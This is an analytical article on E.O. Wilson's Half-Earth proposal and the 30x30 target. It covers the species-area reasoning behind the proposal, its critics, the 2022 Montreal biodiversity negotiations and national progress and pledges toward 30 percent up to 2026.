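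One of Wilson's illustrations also contradicts his formula. In his essay, he says that removing 90 percent of a habitat leaves about half of its species, which is roughly right. He then says that if "10 per cent of the remaining natural habitat" also went, most or all of the surviving species would disappear. Under the formula, that further loss would only reduce the surviving share from 56 to 55 percent. Wilson presumably meant the last 10 percent of the original habitat. The E.O. Wilson Biodiversity Foundation's *Methodology* repeats the mistake.

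### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the protected area is typical of the whole. Carefully chosen reserves can save more species than it predicts, and Hance notes that concentrating them in places like tropical forests and coral reefs could save more than 80 percent of species without exceeding half of the planet. But governments have usually reserved the land they wanted least, which could easily save fewer species than the formula predicts.

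*Species–area relationships and biodiversity loss in fragmented landscapes* (2018) points out that the formula also assumes nothing survives outside the reserves. But white-tailed deer thrive on land fragmented by people, and many less conspicuous species survive on farms. Ecologists have developed a "countryside" version of the formula that accounts for these species, and *Improving extinction projections across scales and habitats using the countryside species-area relationship* (2017) uses it. Wilson's version doesn't account for them, so it could exaggerate the losses.

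Threats other than habitat loss push the error in the opposite direction. Wilson told Hance about the brown tree snake, which reached Guam after the Second World War and ate nearly all of the island's songbirds. Hunting, disease and climate change can also empty a reserve of its animals while all its trees are still standing.

A count of species also ignores how common each one is. Ecologists can allow for this by calculating an "effective number" of species, which gives rare ones less weight. A wood with 991 oaks and one tree each of nine other species has ten species, but its effective number is close to one. *Beyond species-area curves* (2026) used theory and simulations to show that the effective number rises with area like a power law over small areas but in a straight line over large ones. If that result also holds for real habitat loss, reserving half of a large region could keep 84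 percent of its species but not much more than half of its effective number.

### Running the curve backwards

In 2011 Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell argued in *Species-area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss* that using the species-area formula in reverse is a mistake. A surveyor can record an orchid species after seeing a single plant, but a logger eliminates the species only by destroying the last plant, which normally takes a much larger area. Hubbell explained in Scientific American's *Hidden Assumption Inflates Species-Loss Predictions* that the reversed curve assumes any loss of population, however small, dooms the species.

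The overestimate could be as large as 160 percent, according to the Maclean's article *Habitat loss does not play as great a role in extinction*. If Wilson's forecast were wrong by that much, the world would lose about 6 percent of species instead of 16 with half of the planet reserved, and 10 percent instead of 26 with 30 percent reserved. Reserving half would then look safer than Wilson claimed, but the extra 20 percent of the planet would look less necessary.

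Other ecologists disputed the word "always", because the result depends on which parts of the habitat are destroyed. Suppose a strip of forest is divided into squares numbered 1 to 8 and has four species of snail, one living in squares 1 and 2, another in 3 and 4, another in 5 and 6, and another in 7 and 8. In this example, ecologists draw the species-area curve by surveying compact plots. A plot covering squares 1 to 4 has two of the four species, so the reversed curve predicts that clearing half of the forest will eliminate half of the species. That prediction is correct if loggers clear squares 5 to 8. If they clear every second square instead, all four species survive, at least for the moment, and the prediction is too high.

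Henrique Pereira and colleagues raised this objection about shape, while Chris Thomas and Mark Williamson pointed out that habitat loss is not the only cause of extinction. *He and Hubbell reply* (2012) accepted the point about other causes but rejected the one about shape. Jacob Bock Axelsen and colleagues later defended the reversed curve, and He and Hubbell answered them in *Estimating extinction from species-area relationships*.

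*On the decline of biodiversity due to area loss* (Keil, Storch and Jetz, 2015) largely reconciled the two sides. The study examined three groups of organisms on four continents and found that the geometry of the loss explains the crucial difference between the methods. Species disappeared most slowly when habitat was lost at random. They disappeared fastest when the destruction moved inward from the edges of a region, and in that case the share of species lost was almost equal to the share of area lost.

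The results of Half-Earth could therefore vary widely depending on how the reserved 50 percent is arranged. A region reduced to one compact block in the middle might lose close to half of its species, about three times the 16 percent in Wilson's forecast. If the reserved land were scattered across the whole region, as Wilson wanted, the immediate losses could be much smaller than 16 percent. But scattered pieces support small populations, and a snail with only one square left may not last long. The method He and Hubbell used misses these delayed extinctions because it counts a species as surviving until the last individual is gone. The 84 percent figure is a rough guide at best, and it cannot show that 50 percent is the right target rather than 40 or 60 percent.

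### Half of every ecoregion

To represent every kind of habitat, Dinerstein and colleagues applied Wilson's fraction to each of the world's 846 land ecoregions. They measured how much of each ecoregion was in protected areas and how much natural habitat remained outside them, using maps of tree cover for forests and of human land use for everything else. Then they sorted the ecoregions into four groups:

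| Group | What it means | Ecoregions |
|---|---|---|
| Half Protected | More than half of the ecoregion is protected | 98 (12%) |
| Nature Could Reach Half | Protected land and remaining habitat together exceed half | 313 (37%) |
| Nature Could Recover | Together they make up between 20 and 50 percent | 228 (27%) |
| Nature Imperiled | Together they make up 20 percent or less | 207 (24%) |

Of the 98 ecoregions that were already half protected, 26 were tundra. Only two of the 56 tropical dry forest ecoregions were half protected, and none of the 48 temperate grassland ecoregions were. The count of 98 may be too high, because the data could not be used to distinguish well-run reserves from "paper parks", where nobody enforces the rules. In the imperilled ecoregions, an average of 4 percent of the natural habitat remained. Farmers use 99 percent of North America's tallgrass prairie, and Dinerstein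 and colleagues call half protection "inconceivable" in such heavily altered places.

Some proponents of Half-Earth acknowledge that their slogan could wrongly suggest that 50 percent is the right target for every ecoregion. They also worry that governments will fill the quota with rock, ice and desert, or treat it as permission to clear the other half. Clearing half would be disastrous in the Amazon and Congo basins, where the forest has to remain continuous to function ecologically. Donors might also favour ecoregions that can easily reach half and neglect the imperilled ones, whose last fragments are often unusually rich in species.

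The paper cites Namibia, Nepal and Bhutan as evidence that poorer countries can protect a lot of land without expelling people. In Namibia, communities own the wildlife on large conservancies that poachers had largely emptied of animals 25 years earlier, and the national network covers 47 percent of the country. Nepal handed forests over to local communities and gave those in the buffer zones around wildlife parks half of the parks' revenue. Its tigers increased by 61 percent and its rhinos by 31 percent between 2008 and 2013. These are impressive results for conservation by local people, but the paper's own table puts only 20 percent of Nepal in IUCN's protected area categories, so it is a poor example of a country that has reserved half of its land.

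The deadline for protecting half of the world's land was 2050. Governments were adding about 4 percent of that land to protected areas per decade, and Dinerstein and colleagues thought that adding 8 to 10 percent could make the goal achievable. Starting from 15 percent in 2017, those rates would bring the protected share to about 41 to 48 percent by 2050. Their paper cites estimates of $8 billion to $80 billion a year for protecting and restoring enough land.

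### The Global Deal for Nature

The 2017 paper also called for a Global Deal for Nature, a treaty to accompany the Paris climate agreement. Two years later, Dinerstein and colleagues published a detailed version. They divided the half into two targets for 2030: 30 percent of the Earth under formal protection and another 20 percent in "climate stabilization areas". These areas were meant to help keep global warming below 1.5°C by leaving carbon in forests and other natural stores. Dinerstein and colleagues found that 67 percent of land ecoregions could reach 30 percent protection.

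The split made the proposal easier for governments to accept, but it also changed the reason for protecting half. Wilson had wanted the whole 50 percent to save species, but 20 of those percentage points now depended mainly on a climate argument. Land can store plenty of carbon without having many rare animals.

Others have since argued for half on similar grounds. *Diagnosing earth's tipping points* (2025) infers that up to half of the Earth's surface must remain intact because land and sea absorb roughly half of the carbon dioxide people emit. The match between the two halves is weak evidence, since the area needed depends on how much carbon each ecosystem absorbs. *Mapping the planet's critical areas for biodiversity and nature's contributions to people* (2024) has a better argument. It mapped ten benefits that people get from nature and the ranges of 26,709 land vertebrate species, and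 found that conserving about half of the land could maintain 90 percent of those benefits and represent every species at a minimum level. But "conserving" there includes sustainable management as well as protection, so the proposal is similar to the Odums' half. More than a third of that land is also highly suitable for farming, energy, mining or cities.

### People and farmland

In 2019 Judith Schleicher and colleagues estimated that protecting half of the planet could directly affect over one billion people. *Preserving nature does not require human displacement*, by Vynne, Cajune and colleagues, describes and disputes their method. Schleicher's team assumed that half of every ecoregion would become protected and used a population density map to estimate how many people this would affect. They judged where protecting half was more feasible using a map of the human footprint, which shows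 how heavily people have altered the land.

Vynne and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote the Global Deal, reply that they never asked for half of every ecoregion. They would start from the remaining natural land and avoid towns and farmland. The two approaches give very different results in India, where Schleicher's method would protect 1.6 million square kilometres. Only 12.3 percent of India's land is still natural, and Vynne and colleagues say protecting it would displace nobody.

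Vynne and colleagues are right that the 2017 paper did not prescribe half everywhere. But it graded every ecoregion against half and called half "a reasonable goal" even for ecoregions that would need restoration, so Schleicher's reading was understandable. Vynne and colleagues also rebut the claim that a billion people would be "displaced", but the title of Schleicher's paper uses the word "affect". A herder who can stay but must sell most of the herd is affected without being displaced. If heavily farmed countries like India protect much less than half of their territory, countries with more natural land have to protect more than half of theirs for the world to reach 50 percent, and natural land is often inhabited, as Vynne and colleagues' own examples from Namibia and Nepal show.

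The other large drawback is lost food production. In 2018, Zia Mehrabi, Erle Ellis and Navin Ramankutty compared maps of farmland with several ways of reserving half of each ecoregion. They estimated that the world would lose 15 to 31 percent of its cropland and 3 to 29 percent of its food calories from crops, depending on the strategy. At the low end, farmers might make up the difference within a few years, but at the high end many people could go hungry unless diets changed. Ellis had co-written the ecoregion plan a year earlier.

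*Ecological complexity and the biosphere* (2022) reports that crops, settlements and forestry already cover 57 percent of the land, which leaves 43 percent for everything else. Reaching half would therefore require people to restore some of the land they use or to count some working forests toward the total. The largest savings could come from livestock, since Hance reports that about three-quarters of agricultural land goes to feeding farm animals. People could free much of that land by eating less meat, but world meat consumption was still rising when Hance was writing.

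### The "Whole Earth" criticism

Büscher, Fletcher and colleagues set out the best-known case against Half-Earth in 2016. They accept that extinction is an emergency but think Wilson mistook its cause. In their view, the main drivers are resource extraction and consumption, which reserving half of the planet would not reduce. Fossil fuels burned in the human half would still warm the other half. Biologists would want many of the new reserves in the species-rich tropics, so poor communities would give up land because of damage caused mostly by richer people. The proposal would also do little for wildlife that lives among people.

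They concede that Half-Earth "could be progressive" if most of the half consisted of community and Indigenous territories where people could live and work but mining companies could not. They doubt, however, that this is what excites its supporters. Dinerstein and colleagues reply that they do have this in mind, and point to the Dehcho, who set a goal of protecting 50 percent of their own territory. *Which Half?*, from the E.O. Wilson Biodiversity Foundation, also gives Indigenous territories a crucial role. These assurances have some value, but neither Wilson nor the foundation will decide who has to leave a new park in a country with weak land rights.

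The critics propose instead to regulate and redistribute wealth and resources, and to stop pursuing economic growth. They say that halving inequality would do more for conservation than trying to protect half of the Earth. They cite research linking inequality to environmental damage, but do not estimate how many species their programme would save. Nor do they estimate how long it would take, and forests that farmers are clearing this year may be gone before the world economy has changed.

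Philip Cafaro and colleagues replied in 2017 that justice has to include other species as well as poor people, so humans cannot fairly take nearly all of the planet even if they divide it equally among themselves. Helen Kopnina and colleagues defended Half-Earth on similar grounds, arguing that nature has value apart from its usefulness to people. These arguments address critics who consider only human interests, but they do not settle which people should give up the land.

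Some of the disagreement is over a factual question, whether economic growth will increase the demand for land. Wilson expected free markets and better technology to shrink the area each person needs, and Dinerstein and colleagues cite regions where farming became more efficient and woodland returned. Büscher and colleagues think growth will keep increasing the demand for land and resources. Half of the planet could become easier to reserve as countries get richer if Wilson was right, but if his critics are right, pressure on the reserves will increase every year and someone will have to keep defending them.

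The slogan meanwhile gained public and political support. More than 2.3 million people signed a petition for protecting and restoring at least half of the Earth, with the active support of Indigenous peoples as a condition, according to REDD-Monitor, a site critical of carbon offset schemes. After Wilson's death in December 2021, the US congressman Don Beyer announced a resolution in favour of conserving at least 50 percent of the country's lands and oceans, Resilience reports. Cristiana Paşca Palmer, who led the CBD's secretariat until 2019, wanted at least half of the world to become more nature-friendly by 2050. "It's not 50% us versus 50% nature", she said, and she told developing countries that they did not have to close off more land. Wilson's estimate of 84 percent, however, applies to land that remains habitat, not to farms that have become somewhat better for birds.

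## How governments agreed on 30 percent in Montreal

The 30 percent target applied to the sea before it covered the whole planet. In 2003 the World Parks Congress in Durban recommended strict protection for at least 20 to 30 percent of each marine habitat. The next congress, in Sydney in 2014, asked for at least 30 percent of each. IUCN's members adopted that figure in a resolution in Hawaii in 2016, with a 2030 deadline. They also wanted at least 30 percent of the ocean to eventually be free of fishing, mining and all other extraction.

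Governments dropped both conditions before they agreed on Target 3 in Montreal. The target is to conserve 30 percent of the sea as a whole, with only a general request that the system of conserved areas be representative, and people may use those areas. The old target of 10 percent of each biome had become looser in much the same way.

### The campaign and the coalition

In 2018 Hansjörg Wyss, a Swiss billionaire who made a fortune in medical devices, pledged $1 billion over ten years to help protect 30 percent of the planet by 2030. His foundation launched the Campaign for Nature with the National Geographic Society and other partners. The Global Deal for Nature proposed the same percentage and deadline a year later.

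The campaign focused on governments and recruited people who knew how to reach them. Its steering committee had 20 members, including eight former heads of state and two former prime ministers. Several members came from countries that had not yet backed the target, such as Indonesia, South Africa and the Philippines. Before a round of talks in March 2022, the committee publicly urged governments, "including their own", to support the target, according to Campaign for Nature's *Geneva Meetings of the UN CBD*.

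The CBD's secretariat held an expert workshop on the new target in December 2019 at La Prairie, near Montreal. Norway and the National Geographic Society paid for it, so the society was both a partner in the campaign and a funder of the advice that the framework's drafters would use. Enric Sala, the society's explorer-in-residence and a co-author of the Global Deal for Nature, was one of the speakers.

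Some of the 80 participants thought the Aichi percentages had driven governments to act. But the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Thematic Workshop on Area-based Conservation Measures* (2020) also lists what went wrong, including that the percentages "may have created pressure to count anything". Target 11 had required that areas "are conserved", but nobody measured whether they were. The participants suggested making quality the primary focus next time.

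In January 2021 France and Costa Rica launched the High Ambition Coalition for Nature and People, a group of governments that supported 30x30. Governments could join without promising to protect 30 percent of their own territory, which made it easy to recruit members. The coalition began with about 50 countries, had 91 by March 2022 and claimed 116 by the last week of the Montreal meeting, according to Carbon Brief's *COP15* (2022). The other 80 of the CBD's 196 Parties had not joined, and any of them could object.

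### How the wording changed

The target went through several drafts in three years:

| Draft | What it asked governments to conserve by 2030 |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | At least 60 percent of the most important sites and 30 percent of land and sea, with at least 10 percent under strict protection |
| August 2020 | At least 30 percent of "the planet", with a focus on important areas |
| July 2021 | At least 30 percent "globally" of land areas and of sea areas |
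| 18 December 2022 | At least 30 percent of land, inland waters and sea, possibly taken together |
| 19 December 2022 (adopted) | At least 30 percent of land and inland waters, and at least 30 percent of the sea |

The January 2020 draft would have been the hardest to satisfy with unwanted land, because governments would have had to protect 60 percent of the important sites, wherever those were. All three percentages in that draft were in square brackets, which the UN uses to mark text that has not been agreed. Only the 30 percent was still there in August. In the final text, the important sites appear only in a phrase beginning with "especially", and strict protection does not appear at all.

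The word "globally" in the 2021 draft reassured governments that did not want to reserve 30 percent of their own territory. Campaign for Nature reports that countries that had questioned the target accepted it in Geneva in March 2022, as long as each could decide its own contribution based on its circumstances. One country, which the campaign does not name, still blocked the figure and disputed the science behind it.

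This compromise made no one responsible for the total, because the framework does not say which countries must make up for those that protect less than 30 percent. The problem is worse at sea, because governments can create reserves on their own authority only in national waters, which cover about 40 percent of the ocean's surface. To reach 30 percent of the ocean using those waters alone, they would have to protect about 75 percent of them. Governments were still negotiating a treaty that would allow reserves on the high seas, and did not conclude it until 2023.

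The question of whether land and sea had separate targets came up again on the last day. The text that China's presidency released on the morning of 18 December seemed to set a single target of 30 percent for land and sea combined. Tony Juniper, who chaired the British government's conservation adviser, Natural England, publicly complained within hours. Campaign for Nature (2022) asked governments to specify at least 30 percent of each. The ocean covers about 71 percent of the planet, so governments could have met a combined target by protecting about 42 percent of the sea and no land. The adopted sentence calls for 30 percent "of terrestrial, inland water, and of coastal and marine areas", and the second "of" separates the sea from the land. Some freshwater conservationists think rivers and lakes should have their own 30 percent target, but governments can also read the sentence as counting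 them with the land.

The same draft introduced the phrase "sustainable use". Conservation organisations opposed the phrase because it could be used to justify logging or fishing inside reserves. It stayed in, on the condition that any such use be consistent with conservation. That is a real restriction on paper, but each government judges for itself whether its loggers comply.

### Indigenous territories and evictions

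Indigenous peoples had more to lose from the target than most governments did. They traditionally own, manage, use or occupy at least a quarter of the world's land, and much of it is in good condition. Governments that had to increase protected land from 17 to 30 percent were bound to consider these areas for protection.

Indigenous peoples had reason to worry about new protected areas. Grist reports that creating protected areas has led governments in many parts of the world "to violently dispossess Indigenous peoples of their lands". In the 1970s, Kenya removed the Endorois, a herding people, from around Lake Bogoria to make a game reserve. In a ruling that became public in 2010, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights found that Kenya had violated their rights to property, culture and religion, and recommended returning the land. Also in the 1970s, the Democratic Republic of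 the Congo (DRC), then called Zaire, expelled Batwa families from Kahuzi-Biega National Park, which protects eastern lowland gorillas. The commission later ruled against the DRC too.

The violence had not ended by the time of the negotiations. In June 2022, less than two weeks before delegates met in Nairobi to work on the framework, Tanzanian security forces fired on Maasai who were resisting the marking out of a game reserve at Loliondo. A company from the United Arab Emirates had long run trophy hunts there, so the reserve was not intended to benefit only wild animals, and it may not have benefited them at all.

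Brian O'Donnell, the Campaign for Nature's director, acknowledged that many countries do not respect Indigenous rights and wanted the framework to hold them to a standard. The campaign lobbied for Target 3 to require "free, prior and informed consent", which means that a community can refuse a reserve before it is created. WWF faced more serious criticism after BuzzFeed News reported in 2019 that rangers it supported had tortured and killed people. A panel that WWF commissioned found no evidence that its staff had directed or joined in abuses, but criticised it for failing to keep its own human rights commitments. Better treaty wording and better charity rules might prevent some evictions, but neither gives anyone the power to stop a government that has decided to evict people.

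Supporters of the target also argued that Indigenous peoples are the best guardians of wildlife, which would make evicting them self-defeating. At a Campaign for Nature briefing, one speaker said Indigenous peoples protect 85 percent of the world's biodiversity, and Carbon Brief says their lands contain 80 percent of it. In 2024, Álvaro Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues looked for the origin of the 80 percent figure and found no research that supported it. The case against evicting Indigenous peoples doesn't depend on that figure, because many of their territories lose less forest than the land around them, and people who have lived somewhere for centuries have rights there even if its wildlife is unremarkable.

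Indigenous delegates take part in the CBD through the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity (IIFB), which can speak at meetings but has no vote. In Nairobi it asked for explicit references to customary land tenure and to consent, as Nyingi and Tsioumanis (2022) record in *Summary of the Fourth Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group*. It also wanted Indigenous territories to count toward the 30 percent in their own right. Otherwise a community might have to accept a government's park, or the OECM label, to gain recognition for land it already looked after.

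Governments granted much of what Indigenous leaders asked for, but worded it carefully. They had added "equitably governed" in Geneva at the leaders' request, and in Montreal they accepted references to Indigenous peoples' rights and territories. Target 3 does not mention consent, although other parts of the framework do. It also qualifies the reference to territories with "where applicable". Nobody defined that phrase, so a government that dislikes a territorial claim can say it does not apply. Cultural Survival, an Indigenous rights organisation, listed the target among its "areas of concern".

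The IIFB praised the "strong language" on rights and urged governments not to reopen the text. This was probably wise, because governments could have removed wording as well as added it. The ICCA Consortium, a network for territories that communities conserve themselves, welcomed the references to human rights but called the outcome "far from perfect". Viviana Figueroa of the IIFB asked how governments would ensure they met the targets. Funding was a particular worry, since Indigenous peoples and local communities had historically received only about 1 percent of biodiversity funding.

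### The price of agreement

Most of the world's species live in developing countries, which would have to do most of the conserving. Their governments could also withhold consent, and they openly asked for funding in return. On 10 December, Brazil told delegates on behalf of a large group of African, Asian and Latin American countries that an ambitious framework needed a "robust package" of finance and a new fund (Tsioumani, Schabus and colleagues, 2022, *UN Biodiversity Conference Highlights*).

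In Nairobi, Brazil had proposed the fund and demanded $100 billion a year. The European Union, Britain and other donors opposed a separate fund. They preferred the Global Environment Facility (GEF), which had been paying for environmental projects since the early 1990s. Donors also said the CBD should not include "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from the climate negotiations which implies that rich countries should do and pay more because they caused more of the damage.

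At 4 am on 14 December, developing countries walked out of the finance talks, saying that nobody would let them negotiate actual sums. In a statement the next morning, they argued that they would "bear a higher burden than others" in carrying out an ambitious framework. The presidency then asked two ministers, Rwanda's Jeanne d'Arc Mujawamariya and Germany's Jochen Flasbarth, to find a solution.

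The final deal was much closer to the donors' position. Developed countries were to provide at least $20 billion a year by 2025 and $30 billion by 2030. The 2030 figure was less than a third of what Brazil had asked for and half of the $60 billion the Campaign for Nature had recommended. The new fund would be part of the GEF. A broader goal of $200 billion a year included private investment and developing countries' domestic spending. Estimates of the shortfall in conservation funding were around $700 billion. The CBD Alliance, a network of civil society groups, objected to accepting money without regard to its source, because it feared the world might protect 30 percent of the planet with funds "earned through destroying 70%".

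Finance and the 30 percent target had become linked. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–19 December 2022* (2022) describes a "chicken and egg" situation, in which many delegates would not commit to ambitious targets without money, or to money without ambitious targets. Delegates therefore had not discussed the percentage in the negotiating rooms by the time ministers arrived on 16 December, and there were rumours that Turkey, Brazil or even China might try to weaken it. The 30 percent was still in the text that the Chinese presidency released two days later, as one of six documents that governments had to accept or reject together.

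### The last night

Delegates took their seats on the evening of Sunday 18 December to adopt the package, then waited for about six hours. Ahmed, Lloyd Parry and colleagues (2022) report that some left to nap. The presidency published the final text on finance at 2:30 am, and the session opened at 2:54.

Huang Runqiu, China's environment minister and the president of the conference, began going through the documents. The DRC's delegate said he was "unable to support the adoption" of the framework in its current state. His government wanted a separate fund and more money from developed countries. He also spoke about the rights of Indigenous peoples, though the Congolese state had expelled the Batwa from their land in Kahuzi-Biega National Park. Mexico appealed for flexibility, and the delegates applauded. After a short break, Huang announced that the conference would approve all six documents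 together, heard no immediate objection and brought down the gavel.

The DRC, Cameroon and Uganda protested that the presidency had pushed the package through "by force of hand", and Uganda called it a "fraud". The CBD's Parties have never agreed on a rule for voting on matters of substance, so they decide by consensus, which in UN practice means that no Party formally objects. Tsioumani and colleagues report the secretariat's explanation that there had been comments but "no formal objection". That distinction is legally defensible because the DRC's delegate never used the word "object", but it is hard to see what else he could have meant. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's own analysis says that Huang adopted the package "against the stated objection of one party".

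The DRC's environment minister, Ève Bazaiba, settled the matter the same day, though her country could have contested the agreement for months. Before the closing session that evening, Huang went over to shake her hand in what looked like an apology, according to a Guardian story excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *DRC Drops Objections To Seal Deal On Historic Action On Biodiversity*. Bazaiba then congratulated the meeting and asked for the official report to record her country's reservations about the finance target and the decision on funding, but not about the 30 percent. The DRC received no extra money in the text for its objection, but it showed that even one of the world's poorest countries could put the whole agreement in doubt for a day.

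### Who spoke for wildlife

No delegation in Montreal represented animals, though a speaker at the closing session represented children and passed on the thoughts of a six-year-old from India. Conservation organisations came closest to representing other species. BirdLife International spoke for several of these organisations, and IUCN separately appealed for compromise. As observers, they could address the meeting and lobby delegates, but they could not block a decision, and they needed a government to take up any change they wanted in the text.

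Conservationists still had considerable influence. Their campaign had money and well-connected former politicians, and more than half of the Parties publicly supported its central demand. When conservationists complained that the presidency's draft had merged the targets for land and sea, governments fixed the wording in less than a day. That same day, after some Parties noticed that the draft did not mention extinctions, governments also added a 2030 deadline for halting human-caused extinctions of known threatened species.

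Conservationists did less well when their demands would have restricted what people do with land and water. They failed to keep "sustainable use" out of Target 3. Nigeria, speaking in Nairobi for a group of governments called the Blue Leaders, had wanted reserves covering 30 percent of the ocean to allow only light uses such as local community fishing. The final text has no such limit. Other parts of the framework lost numbers or details that would have affected farming and fishing:

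| Subject | Earlier draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Natural ecosystems | Increase their area, connectivity and integrity by at least 15 percent by 2050 | Increase their area "substantially" by 2050 |
| Pesticides | Cut use by two-thirds | Cut overall risk by at least half |
| Harmful subsidies | Named farming and fishing | Named neither, but set a cut of $500 billion a year |

Not all of these changes were bad for wildlife. Some pesticides are dangerous in tiny quantities, so a target for risk can make more sense than one for tonnes, and the figure for subsidies was a substantial gain. But negotiators left the 30 percent figure for area unchanged, while they changed or dropped the figures in several other targets. One likely reason is that a government can choose which areas to protect but not which farms have pests.

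The groups that spoke for wildlife also had to decide what to accept on its behalf, since they could not consult it as the IIFB could consult Indigenous delegates before endorsing the text. Karl Burkart, of the environmental organisation One Earth, compared 30 percent to the Paris climate agreement's weaker temperature limit, 2°C, and 50 percent to its stronger one, 1.5°C. Canada's environment minister, Steven Guilbeault, compared 30x30, together with the goal of halting and reversing biodiversity loss, to 1.5°C. The Campaign for Nature said that the outlook for leopards, butterflies and sea turtles would "markedly improve" if governments approved the draft. If 30 percent turns out to be too little, wild animals will suffer the consequences of a decision they had no way to reject.

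### What the agreement obliges governments to do

The CBD is a treaty, and Article 8 requires each Party to establish a system of protected areas "as far as possible and as appropriate". Carbon Brief's statement that no component of the CBD is legally binding is therefore too sweeping. But Article 8 gives no percentage. The 30 percent figure is in Target 3 of the framework, which the Parties adopted as a decision of their conference, and that decision only "urges" them to carry it out. A government that protects only 12 percent of its land has not broken the treaty by missing Target 3.

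The Parties relied on reporting instead. Each was to revise its national biodiversity plan by the next conference, COP16, and to submit progress reports in 2026 and 2029. The Parties would review global progress at COP17 and COP19. Countries "may" then take the results into account when they revise their plans. Clement Metivier of WWF welcomed the reviews but regretted that this last step was voluntary. A negotiator who had worked on the text told Carbon Brief that it could not have been any "legally tighter".

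On 16 December delegates agreed that the reviews would be "facilitative, non-intrusive, and non-punitive", would respect national sovereignty and would avoid placing an undue burden on developing countries, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 16 December 2022* (2022). Poorer countries had a fair argument for the last condition, since they were taking on expensive work before receiving the money for it. But the promise not to punish also protects rich countries that fail to provide that money.

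The main pressure left on governments is publicity, which depends on what they have to publish. According to the official press release, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *COP15*, countries would report the percentage of land and sea they had effectively conserved. But the headline indicator the Parties adopted for Target 3 was "coverage of protected areas and other effective area-based conservation measures", so governments have to publish how much area they conserve but not how effectively they conserve it.

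## National pledges and progress toward 30 percent by 2026

Nearly four years after the Montreal agreement, protected and conserved areas cover about 20 percent of the world's land and 10 percent of the sea, according to Campaign for Nature's *30x30 Global Assessment 2026* (2026). They cover only 1.5 percent of the high seas, which belong to no country. More than 50 countries and territories already protect or conserve at least 30 percent of their land, and 23 have passed 30 percent at sea.

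In 2024 the official count was 17.6 percent of land and 8.4 percent of the sea, according to Outlook Business's *UN Biodiversity Reports Warn of Declining Species as Conservation Efforts Struggle* (2024). If the two counts are comparable, coverage has been growing by roughly one percentage point a year on land and at sea. At that pace, about 24 percent of land and 13 percent of the sea would be under conservation in 2030. Meeting the 30 percent target would require growth of 2.5 points a year on land and 5 at sea.

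Newer reserves have not closed the old gaps in protection between habitats. The Campaign for Nature estimates that 13 percent of grasslands, 12 percent of boreal forests and 3 percent of offshore and deep-sea ecosystems are protected. It also estimates that only 14 percent of threatened species have enough protected habitat, compared with the 21.7 percent that Maxwell and colleagues found for 2019. Protected land has grown since then, so the lower figure is probably due to the two studies using different species or definitions of "enough".

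### Who does the counting

Governments supply most of the data in the UN's database of protected areas. In recent years, several have withdrawn data from public view, and analysts have had to fill the gaps with records from 2015.

The Campaign for Nature exists to promote the 30 percent target, and its director, Brian O'Donnell, helped lead the assessment it calls "independent". The campaign has an interest in making the target look both achievable and in need of more money. The assessment's coverage figures are still credible, since they fit the official trend and staff from the UN centre that runs the database advised on the report. Its recommendations for governments deserve more caution.

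Correct figures for marine coverage can differ by a factor of two, depending on whether they include the high seas. The CBD Secretariat's *Draft global report on collective progress* (2026) counts only national waters and puts coverage at more than 20 percent, twice the campaign's figure. Of the campaign's 10 percentage points, 0.9 are on the high seas and 9.1 are in national waters. National waters make up about 40 percent of the ocean, so about 23 percent of them are covered.

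### Dividing the target among countries

The 30 percent target is global, so the result depends on what governments' separate pledges add up to. *From global ambition to national commitments* (Immerzeel, Kok and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch national environmental assessment agency PBL, is the most thorough attempt to add them up. The researchers analysed the national targets that 140 Parties had submitted by December 2025, using a language model to help sort them. Of those Parties, 135 had at least one target that corresponded to Target 3.

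On land and inland waters, 54 percent of the Parties pledged 30 percent or more, and 16 percent pledged less. Another 4 percent gave an area in square kilometres, and 19 percent gave no number. Many of the Parties that gave no number said they intended to expand their reserves or manage them better.

Immerzeel and colleagues say that a fair division would not require the same percentage from every country, and a government that pledges only 20 percent may have little natural land left. But to reach 30 percent globally, pledges below 30 percent must be offset by pledges above it. Only 6 percent of Parties pledged more than 30 percent, while almost half adopted 30 percent as their national target.

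The number of countries that meet the target is also a poor measure of how much land will be conserved. Suppose a country of 800,000 square kilometres pledges 20 percent, and two countries of 100,000 square kilometres pledge 30 and 40 percent. Two of the three pledges meet the target, but the three countries together would conserve only 23 percent of their land.

PBL therefore converted the pledges into areas. It mapped the protected areas and OECMs that existed in 2020, merged those that overlapped, and calculated each country's coverage. It then replaced that coverage with the country's 2030 pledge. If a government had given no number, PBL assumed its coverage would stay at the 2020 level. The study leaves out Antarctica and the United States, which is not a Party.

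| Region | Land covered in 2020 | Pledged for 2030 | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 19.2% | 26.4% | 7.2 |
| Americas | 21.6% | 39.0% | 17.4 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 13.2% | 26.8% | 13.6 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 15.3% | 16.2% | 0.9 |
| All Parties | 15.7% | 27.5% | 11.8 |

Europe and Central Asia pledged hardly any new land, although France had helped found the coalition that campaigned for 30x30. This is partly due to PBL's method, which counted only the targets of EU member countries and left out anything promised only at EU level, even though the European Union is itself a Party. Any large country in the region that gave no number also lowers the average. Even so, the Americas are the only region whose pledges exceed 30 percent, and the world total depends heavily on governments there keeping their pledges.

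### What the pledges add up to

Three different projections for 2030 circulated before the 2026 biodiversity conference. The Straits Times' *World leaders urged to ‘course correct’ as UN nature goals fall short* (2026) gave 27 percent of land and 12 percent of the oceans. PBL gave 27.5 percent of land, and the UN's draft report gave about 23 percent. They disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things:

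| Projection for 2030 | Percentage of what | Which pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 27.5% (Immerzeel and colleagues) | Land and inland waters of the CBD's Parties | National targets as of April 2026 |
| About 23% (CBD Secretariat's draft) | The same land and inland waters | An earlier version of PBL's calculation |
| About 12% (Campaign for Nature) | The whole ocean, including the high seas | Existing commitments |

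The 23 percent covers land and inland waters but not the sea, although the draft's wording, "terrestrial and inland water areas combined", is easy to misread as including it. If governments conserved 27.5 percent of the land and 12 percent of the ocean, the total would be only about 16 percent of the planet's surface.

PBL's total for land rose from 23.3 percent in December to 27.5 percent in April, after 22 countries supplied new data. This 4.2-point rise is inconsistent with the regional figures published beside it, because the total is an average of four regions and no region's pledges rose by more than 2 points. Weighting the regions by their approximate land areas gives about 26 percent for December and 27 percent for April. The April total is therefore roughly right, and the December total, which apparently went into the UN's draft, was probably too low.

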